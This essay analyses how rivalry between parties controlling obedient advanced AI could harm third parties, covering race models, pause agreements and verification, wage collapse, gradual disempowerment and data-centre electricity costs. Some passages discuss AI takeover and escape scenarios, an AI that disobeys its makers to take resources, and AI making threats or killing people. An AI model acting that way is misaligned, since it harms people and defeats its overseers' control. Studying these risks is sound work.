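Someone who controls advanced AI and has no rivals can spend a month protecting people and still own everything afterwards, but a rival could use that month to take some of it. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He argued that growing a couple of days faster barely changes what a whole civilisation can gather in the long run, but can win one side of a conflict a much larger share. That side might wreck the climate, or seize the resources people need to survive, for a gain that would hardly matter without a rival.

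Christiano was writing about AI systems that nobody controls, but his reasoning applies to any two parties who want the same resources and don't trust each other. Two presidents with obedient AIs could easily be in that position. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the rivalry might end before either side had built much industry, but the two sides would still compete for the lead first.

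### What a month does to the balance

Suppose two principals have equally large economies, and one of them loses a month of growth to protect people, about as long as Christiano and Greenblatt guessed it would take. If both economies double in a time *T* and the delay is *d*, the careful side ends up with this share of the total:

*1 ÷ (1 + 2^(d/T))*

| Both economies double every | Careful side's share after a month's delay |
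|---|---|
| Year | 48.6% |
| Three months | 44.2% |
| Month | 33.3% |
| Week | About 5% |

The first row is probably the best guide to the early years. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its output about once a year. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure for robot factories built with present technology. Growth would be slower at first, since Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. Monthly or weekly doubling would need much better technology, though Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes eventual doubling in a matter of weeks as plausible.

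A single month's delay would therefore barely change the balance at first, but continuing generosity would change it far more. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output and leaves the rest for people to consume would double every 20 months. If its rival reinvested everything and doubled every 12 months, the generous side's share would fall from 50% to 20% in five years and to about 6% in ten. For this reason, Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. Rivalry may therefore threaten long-term support for third parties more than it threatens a one-time effort to build shelters.

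Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in this kind of growth. One plausible reason is that they can hold down consumption and clear land without people's consent.

A small gap might also widen by itself. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy of initial size *Y₀* has grown by time *t* to

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

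where *k* sets the overall pace. A bigger economy grows faster in this model because it can produce more of the AI and robots that do its work. Suppose the careful side starts 5.6% smaller, which is what a month's delay does under yearly doubling. By the time its rival has grown tenfold, the careful side has about 39% of the total, and by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold, it has about 13%. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that feeds itself like this.

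The model treats the two economies as isolated from each other, which Forethought doubts is realistic. Countries trade, and copying a technology is easier than inventing it. A leader trying to outgrow everyone else would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, keep out spies and prevent rivals from taking its robots apart. If it failed, the careful side could copy whatever the rival had learned during the lost month, and the gap might close. But a leader that could prevent copying might well accept the loss of trade, since, as Forethought observes, a few weeks of slower growth could seem acceptable in exchange for economic dominance.

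### A race to claim the solar system

A country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by using it to claim valuable resources that nobody owns yet. The Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than any country that stayed on Earth. Forethought considers two cases. If rivals claimed space in proportion to the size of their economies, a split of 51.4% to 48.6% would last long after both economies had stopped growing. If the first to arrive could shut the others out, a side that arrived a month later because it was more careful could lose almost everything.

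Nobody knows which is more likely. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* could not tell whether anything about settling the solar system would itself favour the first mover. In November 2026 a Forethought podcast, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, discussed several things that might: scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and material already in space, which needs no launch. It also covered why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could use this to lock rivals out, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. One guest, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but refrain from using it.

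The law on extracting resources in space is unsettled. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and Luxembourg have passed laws that let private firms do it, but the Stimson Center, a think tank, says these laws appear inconsistent with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. The Federation of American Scientists (2023) proposed that countries register where and when they plan to operate on a celestial body, and that the United Nations set up a process for settling competing claims.

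Such rules could also protect people on Earth. If a treaty fixed each country's share before anyone could reach it, no country would lose its share by arriving a month late, so a principal would have less reason to rush the industry that builds the rockets. A rule that gave each site to whoever got there first would keep the race going.

### The choice as a game

The dilemma is clearest with monthly doubling. Suppose the principal on each side values all the resources at 100 points and the safety of third parties at 10. Each side can either wait a month to protect people or rush. Both industries share one planet, so people suffer if either side rushes. The first number in each cell is the first side's score.

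| | Second side waits | Second side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First side waits | 50, 50 | 23, 57 |
| First side rushes | 57, 23 | 40, 40 |

The first side does better by rushing whatever the second side does. It scores 57 instead of 50 if the second side waits, and 40 instead of 23 if the second side rushes. The same is true for the second side, so both rush and score 40 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The principals gain nothing from the harm to third parties here, because they split the resources equally whether they both wait or both rush. Both would therefore prefer a binding agreement to wait.

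The outcome changes if the principals care more. Rushing alone gains 16.7 points of resources, so a principal who valued third parties' safety at more than that would wait if the rival could be trusted to wait too. With yearly doubling, the threshold is only 1.4 points. But even a principal above the threshold would rush after concluding that the rival was going to, since waiting would then give up resources and save nobody. (If each industry endangered different people, a principal who cared enough about its own neighbours would have a reason to wait alone.)

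Equal rivals with any concern for third parties would both gain from a reliable agreement, but a clear leader might not. If racing would bring the leader 90% of the resources and an agreement only 60%, the leader would agree only if it valued other people's safety more than the 30% it would give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which a side that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and a side that loses safely gets 1 − *W*. If *W* is small, losing safely is nearly as good as winning safely, so neither side has much reason to hurry.

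Fear of a rival may be less of an obstacle to a joint pause in AI development than it seems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But if the multiple is 1 and two equally capable countries pause together, neither loses security.

People seem to react to their rivals' choices and progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, 338 of whom entered the main analysis, and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more each round, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how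 often people chose Unsafe. They chose it more after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two findings come from unplanned analyses. Because the players bore the risk themselves, the experiment may understate how recklessly people would race if strangers bore it.

### What the rivals would have to check

The most detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when such a pause could hold. In Gan's model, both countries pay for monitoring, and if one catches the other cheating in time, it starts racing again. The agreement can work if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

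In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating on a pause unprofitable. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it can catch up with the leader. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Cooperation can last for about 19 months in this example, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Near equals have even less time to respond, because a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

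This agreement is harder to sustain if we assume that the AI obeys. Of the 1.5 points each country gains by cooperating, 0.9 come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Setting that risk to zero reduces the gain to 0.6 and makes cheating more tempting. For the agreement to hold, each country would then need about 54 months to respond to cheating, instead of 6.9, and it has at most 12. Concern for third parties could still sustain the agreement, but Gan's formulas imply that each country would have to value their safety at about a fifth of what it expected to have after an equal race. Faint goodwill might be enough for a patient ruler with no rivals, but it would make no difference here. Fear of a war between the two countries might help more. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the change is more reliable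 than its size.

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI pause would mostly look at computers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the checks might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) also propose tracking AI chips and verifying their use. They think this would be technically sufficient today, but warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

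An agreement to protect third parties would have to cover mines, power stations and robot factories too. Some violations would be obvious, such as building an industry large enough to overheat the planet. Preparations would be harder to detect, because a country could secretly stockpile robots and then expand all at once. Herd expects computing and manufacturing to move to smaller and more varied sites, including some underground, underwater or in orbit. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor nearly every industrial and computing site.

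Verification can still help if it slows down a country that cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement is likely to be more stable because a country that breaks it cannot easily build a large lead. Plan A would also put some new data centres in other countries, such as American data centres in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. People in Mongolia might reasonably object to the risk of an attack near their homes.

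### A third rival

Rushing is more tempting with three principals than with two. If three equal economies double every month, a side that rushes alone ends up with 50% instead of 33%, which raises its share by half. With two principals, rushing alone raises it by only a third. If two of the three agree to wait and the other rushes, the two that wait get 25% each and their caution fails to protect anyone.

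An agreement between the two strongest powers may achieve little unless they can bring in other powers or stop them. Binder makes this point about automated industry in general. If one US state bans the robots, the factories move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States and China both forgo them, they still have to keep every other country from importing or developing them. Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

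When there are at least three rivals, some can also ally against the others. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought doubts that this fear would always stop them, because a shared ideology or an AI-enforced promise could reassure them.

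Adding rivals does not always make language models more reckless. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of the Safe and Unsafe game in groups of three to five, and Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size. Some models could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race, so this is weak evidence about what competent advisers would recommend.

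### When third parties could become rivals

Rivalry also strengthens the motive Soares described, the fear that third parties will build a competing AI, because they could now help a rival's AI as well. Even a village with no ore to take may have a lot to fear from a principal who thinks its engineers are building an AI. Moving the engineers would not solve the principal's problem, since they could build it somewhere else.

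This motive would endanger some people much more than others. Governments, AI researchers and the owners of chip factories would be obvious targets, while a farmer would be at risk mainly as a bystander in a war. The danger would spread to more people if AI became easy enough for almost anyone to build.

Herd's earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a world with many obedient AIs as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst person may attack first. Even a fairly decent person who gets a powerful AI early therefore has a motive to stop everyone else from building one. That person could hack other projects and then monitor people to prevent new ones. Herd warns that such an attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

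A commenter saw a contradiction here. They argued that if an attack wins easily, it must also be easy to stop other people from building AI, and that if stopping them is hard, no attack can win for good. Herd replied that an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody.

A principal with a very strong AI could guard people instead of killing them, and Christiano argued against Soares that this would take few resources. But Christiano also thought a weaker AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might kill them because it could not otherwise be sure they wouldn't resist. During a race, a principal might have to decide how to treat third parties while the AI was still fairly weak and needed for other work. Guarding people could also be harder if a rival's AI were helping them. However, attacking third parties could drive them to the rival for protection, so the principal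 would have a reason to treat them well while the contest lasts.

### One holder or several

Herd concludes in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the fewer people who control the most powerful AI at first, the safer everyone is. A single holder would have no rivals to race against or fear. With many holders, each could use AI to invent new weapons or build a stronger AI, and everyone else would need a defence against every kind of attack. Herd compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. Preventing its misuse would require constant surveillance, and whoever ran the surveillance would again hold most of the power.

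Other proposals would spread control of advanced AI. Plan A would distribute power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *How to make the future better* warns against letting any one country dominate, because even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs human labour for its economy or its army. It also favours reducing the need other countries feel to race, and suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project.

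Herd's argument is strongest for the period after one side has won. Before then, the prospect of a single winner makes every month matter so much, because the loser may be left with nothing. Rivals who were confident of keeping a fair share would have less reason to hurry. A policy of concentrating power could therefore make third parties less safe during the years when industry is growing fastest, unless one side was already too far ahead to catch. Herd expects leaders to sabotage their competitors and finds only one lasting standoff fairly plausible, between the United States and China, with nuclear weapons deterring each side.

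Spreading control also has a weakness, because several holders restrain each other only where they have a reason to. Two principals who respected each other's strength could agree to divide a province, and its residents would be no safer than under one principal. They would be better off if one of the principals cared about or needed them, or if the residents had their own AI that could make the province harder to seize. Herd considers a similar argument, that private firearms can make it harder for a state to oppress its citizens, but doubts that people with weaker AI could do much against a far stronger AI.

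The number of parties that control advanced AI also matters. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a time, much as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely unless the AIs find ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

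## Crowding out through prices, property and lost bargaining power

Even a principal who has no rivals, obeys every law and wishes nobody harm could take away what other people live on by paying more for it. In the example of the growing company, the power station sold its electricity to the highest bidder and the landlord sold the farmland for a good price, so both sellers were better off. The households that had been buying the electricity and the tenants who had been renting the land lost them because they could not match the AI's offers.

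Markets have crowded people out before, when rich people far away got resources that local people needed. The economist Noah Smith gives two examples in his 2024 Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Large farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

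The harm from a higher price depends on what people can pay. If AI made everyone ten times as rich, most households would hardly notice a doubling of their electricity bills. But most people live on wages, and an AI that can do their jobs may lower their wages.

### Why people might still find well-paid work

Smith accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they do best relative to the other things they could do, even if someone else does it better.

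Suppose some computing power can run an AI doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it on the patient would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor. Smith says the argument still holds if AI becomes cheaper, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for AI.

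The argument works only if something limits the number of AIs without also limiting people. Smith suggests computing power, because human workers do not run on it. Energy would not work as the limit, because people need it too. If owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith doubts that this will happen soon, because chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Even so, when he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for laws that stop AI from using too much of the land and energy people need.

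### A wage that cannot buy a day's food

Suppose a cleaner needs 50 kilowatt-hours of energy a day to stay alive, including the energy to grow food and heat a room. This is slightly less than the average person's share of world energy use. A robot can do the cleaner's work on 10 kilowatt-hours a day, including the energy to build and repair it. Nobody will pay the cleaner more than a robot would cost.

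| Situation | Energy price per kilowatt-hour | Daily cost of a robot, and so the cleaner's highest wage | Daily cost of food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots scarce | $0.20 | $300 | $10 |
| Robots plentiful | $0.20 | $2 | $10 |
| Robots plentiful, energy scarce | $2 | $20 | $100 |

Smith's argument works while robots are scarce. A robot costs $300 a day because it could earn that much elsewhere, so the cleaner can charge almost as much. Once factories can build as many robots as anyone wants, competition between their owners lowers the price to the cost of the energy a robot uses. The cleaner still has a comparative advantage, but earns only a fifth of what it takes to stay alive. If industry bids up the price of energy tenfold, the cleaner's wage and cost of living both rise tenfold, so the wage still covers only a fifth of what the cleaner needs.

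Matthew Barnett makes the general case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In an economy without AI, starvation eventually puts a floor under wages, because deaths make workers scarcer. If machines can replace people completely, the cost of running a machine sets the floor instead. Barnett expects machines to eventually do more work per unit of energy than people, because people tire, lose concentration and did not evolve for modern jobs.

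His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ*

Here *L* is labour, whether from people or AI, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *a × Y ÷ L*.

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If the stock of factories and roads also grows 100-fold, wages fall by 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would offset that fall. But the amount of land stays fixed, so without any improvement in technology its rent rises 63-fold. A worker who owned no land could therefore be in serious trouble even if wages did not fall.

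Barnett thinks better technology may keep wages up for many years. Eventually, he argues, innovation will run into physical limits, and the scarcity of land and energy will matter more. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that even if wages fell that low, people could live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity.

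Wages might fall with little warning. In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that automation will probably raise wages until it passes some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. Smith describes the same pattern in a model by Korinek and Suh. Better machines make people's work more valuable as long as some tasks still need a person, but once machines can do every task, people become a poor substitute for them. Governments that waited for wages to fall might therefore have very little time to act.

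### When taking pays better than trade

Someone who needs other people's work has a selfish reason not to ruin them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues from this that even an AI that cares nothing for people would usually not take everything. The AI in his paper disobeys its makers and wants zinc, which people own. An obedient AI whose owner is indifferent to those people would face the same payoffs, so his reasoning about incentives applies to it too.

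Thompson begins with an AI that a government can punish. The letters below stand for gains, harms and costs.

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades for the zinc | *Eₐ* | *Eₕ* |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | *Sₐ* | *−Hₕ* |
| The AI steals it and people punish the theft | *−Pₐ* | *−Cₕ* |

The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so *Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ*. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it (*Cₕ*) than they lose from the theft itself (*Hₕ*). If *Cₕ < Hₕ*, the AI expects punishment and trades. Otherwise, it expects no punishment and steals.

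Next, Thompson supposes that AIs are too strong to punish but that there are several of them, and people can move their zinc production from one AI's territory to another's. Because people would leave after a theft, a patient AI skims some of the zinc instead of taking it all. Suppose theft yields 10 now but only 2 in each later period, while skimming yields 6 every time. If *Tₐ* is the yield from skimming, *sₐ* is what the AI gets after people leave, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, it skims when

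*δ × (Sₐ − sₐ) ≥ Sₐ − Tₐ*

With these numbers, the AI will skim if 8*δ* is at least 4, which means it gives the next period at least half the weight of this one.

Thompson argues that if people have nowhere to go, a single, lasting ruler would have an "encompassing interest" in what they produce, because the ruler can take everything they make. People who lose everything make only what they have to, so theft again yields 10 once and 2 afterwards. A patient ruler does better by taxing them at 6, under the same condition as for skimming.

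In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves little to steal, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance. It will pay if *β*, the weight it gives to the delayed payoff, is at least its gain from ignoring people divided by its gain from trade. If ignoring them is worth 3 and trade is worth 5, *β* has to be at least 0.6.

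Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish theft, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He adds that even an AI that enslaved people would feed them and keep them healthy if this raised their output.

### An owner who no longer needs anyone

A human owner is easier to punish than Thompson's most powerful AI, at least while courts and police function. The owner may also be less patient than a digital mind, which Thompson expects to care about the distant future because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. A company or a royal family could take a longer view than an individual owner.

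Adding an owner to the model also shows that it omits harm to people outside a trade. Thompson treats humanity as a single party that owns the zinc, so in the model trade is always best for humanity. In the opening example, the landlord and the power station traded with the AI, and the tenants and households suffered as a result. Sanctions against theft would not have helped them, because nobody stole anything.

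A greater difficulty is that people's work may be worth less than the resources they use. Thompson argues in a footnote that comparative advantage would give a ruler something to tax. Although an AI could mine the zinc itself, it would leave the mining to people because it has better uses for its computing power. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people produce enough to pay for their food, as the cleaner's wages showed.

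Suppose the owner could replace the people with machines that earn 8 per period from the same land. Driving the people off would then yield 10 immediately and 8 in each later period, compared with 6 per period from taxing them. Taxing would be the better choice only if *δ* were at least 2, but *δ* cannot exceed 1. A more patient owner has an even stronger reason to drive the people off, because the later periods, in which machines would earn more than taxes, matter more to that owner.

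The other protections fail for the same reason. The owner loses nothing of value if people refuse to work, and would be glad to have their land if they left. Thompson thinks an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But an owner who needs nothing from people may still want their land, and people who earn almost nothing could pay very little. They would have to rely on the owner's goodwill or on a government willing to punish the owner.

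### States that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers

Governments may also come to need people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states depend on them for taxes, administration and defence. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI could do the work of these taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police officers.

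Much of this applies directly to obedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence even if each AI did what its user asked. They also discuss AI systems that effectively own themselves, which would not be under human control. If people keep control of AI systems, the power that ordinary citizens lose goes to the people who direct those systems.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than now, while their share of wealth and their say in how society runs shrink. In absolute disempowerment, AI outcompetes them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to buy necessities, even though the economy is rich. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, with danger coming only after the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short.

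Governments could tax AI profits and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then lose bargaining power with the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it is funded by AI profits instead and pays its citizens an income, they depend on it much more than it depends on them.

Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that can sell oil has less reason to educate people or help them earn a living, because it does not need to tax them. Likewise, firms that can use AI have less reason to train or pay workers, and a state that gets its money from those firms' profits has less reason to invest in its people.

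Oil states vary widely, however. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences mainly to threats of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to buy their people's support. AI-run surveillance and policing could make those threats less credible.

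Norway has done better still. It has saved over $300,000 per citizen from its oil, but it was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found any. Its government also still needs taxpayers, since only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil. There is not yet any example of how a democracy behaves when it needs almost nobody's work.

Researchers disagree about how likely the bad outcomes are. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as unlikely but very serious. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but his estimate is a poor guide to the risk from AI that stays under human control, because the future he considers most likely begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with AI escaping control.

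### What data centres have done so far

AI companies already compete with households for electricity. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres of all kinds use about 4.5% of the country's electricity and will use 9.5 to 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

For the country as a whole, the measured effect on bills is small, and researchers disagree about its direction. Companies may choose to build where power is already cheap, which makes simple comparisons between regions misleading. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, avoids this problem by using a 1947 plan for interstate highways, which helps predict where data centres are but should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices. It found that doubling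 data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5%. One likely reason is that more customers shared the cost of the grid. But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in prices after the first data centres arrived in a sample of US counties.

The American Public Power Association notes that EPRI's data cover 2015 to 2024, and things may have changed since. National retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. Storrow (2026) suggests in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that data centres may have begun to outgrow some regional grids that year.

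The effect is much larger in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. That price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been at least $325 in each auction since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey government report. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres, Utility Dive reports. That works out at about $110 a year for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. A poor family would notice the increase, but it is far too small to make electricity unaffordable for most people.

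PJM's experience suggests that the speed of demand growth matters as well as its size. A new data centre may help to pay for the grid if suppliers can keep up, but when demand grows faster than anyone can build power plants, existing customers have to bid against data centres for electricity. An industry that doubled every year would put far more grids in that position.

The effects on land are tiny so far. Andy Masley, a writer who defends data centres, calculates that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024, 77 times as much land as data centres will occupy in 2028 (quoted in Willison 2026). This implies that data centres will occupy about 3,500 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the country. Generating their electricity also takes land. Masley's *Data center land use issues are fake* gives a middle forecast of 450 terawatt-hours of electricity use in 2028.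 Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would need about 5,100 square kilometres to supply that, more than the data centres themselves.

Smith, drawing on Masley, also thinks data centres use little water, because they reuse most of their cooling water. Neither is an official source, and data centres could still cause a problem in a dry town even if their national water use is low. They also compete with phone and laptop makers for memory chips, but people can go without a new laptop more easily than without heating.

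### What votes, shares, taxes and planning law can protect

Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight back, sometimes before the harm arrives.

American politics gives him some support. In August 2025, 43% of Americans said they would support a data centre near them and 42% were opposed. About a year later, 21% were in favour and 71% were opposed, as Smith reports in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. New York paused data-centre construction in July 2026, and Texas followed in August. But these voters live in states that still need their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which could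 make such pauses harder to win.

Income from shares could replace lost wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this view. In the earlier example, a cleaner who earned $2 a day would need another $8 to stay alive, or $80 once energy became ten times as expensive. Shares in a power station might keep up with that increase, but cash savings would not. People who own neither would need help from someone else.

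Land is safer in some ways because its owner can refuse to sell. That protects villagers who own their homes, but not tenants, and governments can force sales. Duvenaud fears that a future government might see a family's acre as a selfish waste when the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He also points out that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. By his account they ended up only a little poorer, which is closer to losing relative power than to ruin.

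Taxes could spread the gains to people who own nothing, but governments would have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that rich countries rely mainly on taxing income from work, which could shrink just when people most need support. Taxing energy or AI profits would avoid this problem, unless the owners of AI had enough influence to block such a tax.

Regulators can also limit prices directly. Pennsylvania's governor sued PJM over rising costs, and the settlement capped the auction price. Without the cap, the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72 instead of $325, Techstrong IT reports. But a cap does not add supply, and PJM fell short of its reserve target by about 210 megawatts in the auction for 2026/27 and by 6,520 in the next, according to Utility Dive. If the shortage led to blackouts, somebody would have to decide whether homes or data centres lost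 power first.

Planning law could settle that in advance. Smith suggests either redistributing income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for people alone. He favours limits on data centres in the long run, although he thinks banning them now would badly damage the American economy. A reserve would protect people from rising prices better than a fixed cash payment. Someone entitled to 50 kilowatt-hours a day would still get 50 if the price went up a hundredfold.

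For eight billion people, that entitlement would come to about 17 terawatts, which is more than four-fifths of the energy the world uses now but less than a tenth of a per cent of what an industry would use after ten years of doubling. The promise would therefore become much easier to keep as the industry grew. Governments would probably have to make it early, while they still needed their citizens' work and taxes. They would also have to decide whether people could sell their share, since someone with debts might sell years of it to a data centre.

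## How humans have treated other species and other peoples

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have about as much power over them as people have over most animals. Several writers have used animals to explain what advanced AI might do to humanity, and their conclusions depend a good deal on which animal they chose.

Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that humans will end up in the same position relative to machines as gorillas are now in relative to humans. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he recalls that about ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and says that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) attributes people's power over other species to human intelligence.

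The physicist Stephen Hawking used the example of ants in a 2015 online answer that the Future of Life Institute reproduced. He wrote that hardly anyone steps on ants out of malice, but if you are building a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill in the valley, "too bad for the ants". He used the same example in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes an extract.

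In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he thinks cows survive largely because nobody yet knows how to turn their matter into something people would rather have, and that laboratory-grown meat could change this. He also says that horse numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them.

All three men had disobedient AI in mind. If a principal keeps control of the AI, the gorilla problem is solved for the principal, but third parties could still be in the gorillas' position. In that case, the way people treat animals is direct evidence about humans, including the principal, and not only an analogy for how a machine might behave.

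### What happened to the animals

Most of the harm people do to wildlife on land fits Hawking's description. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, drew on 163 studies that each compared at least two causes of recent losses. They ranked the causes by how they fared against each other, which gives an order of importance but no percentage for each:

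1. Changes in the use of land and sea, mainly the spread and intensification of farming.
2. Direct exploitation, mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade.
3. Pollution.
4. Climate change.
5. Invasive species.

On land, land use clearly caused more biodiversity loss than exploitation, but worldwide the difference was not statistically significant. In the sea, exploitation was the largest cause. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. The Natural History Museum's *Destruction of forests and grasslands is biggest cause of biodiversity loss* points out that climate change has so far ranked only fourth on land, so land use has done more damage there than warming has.

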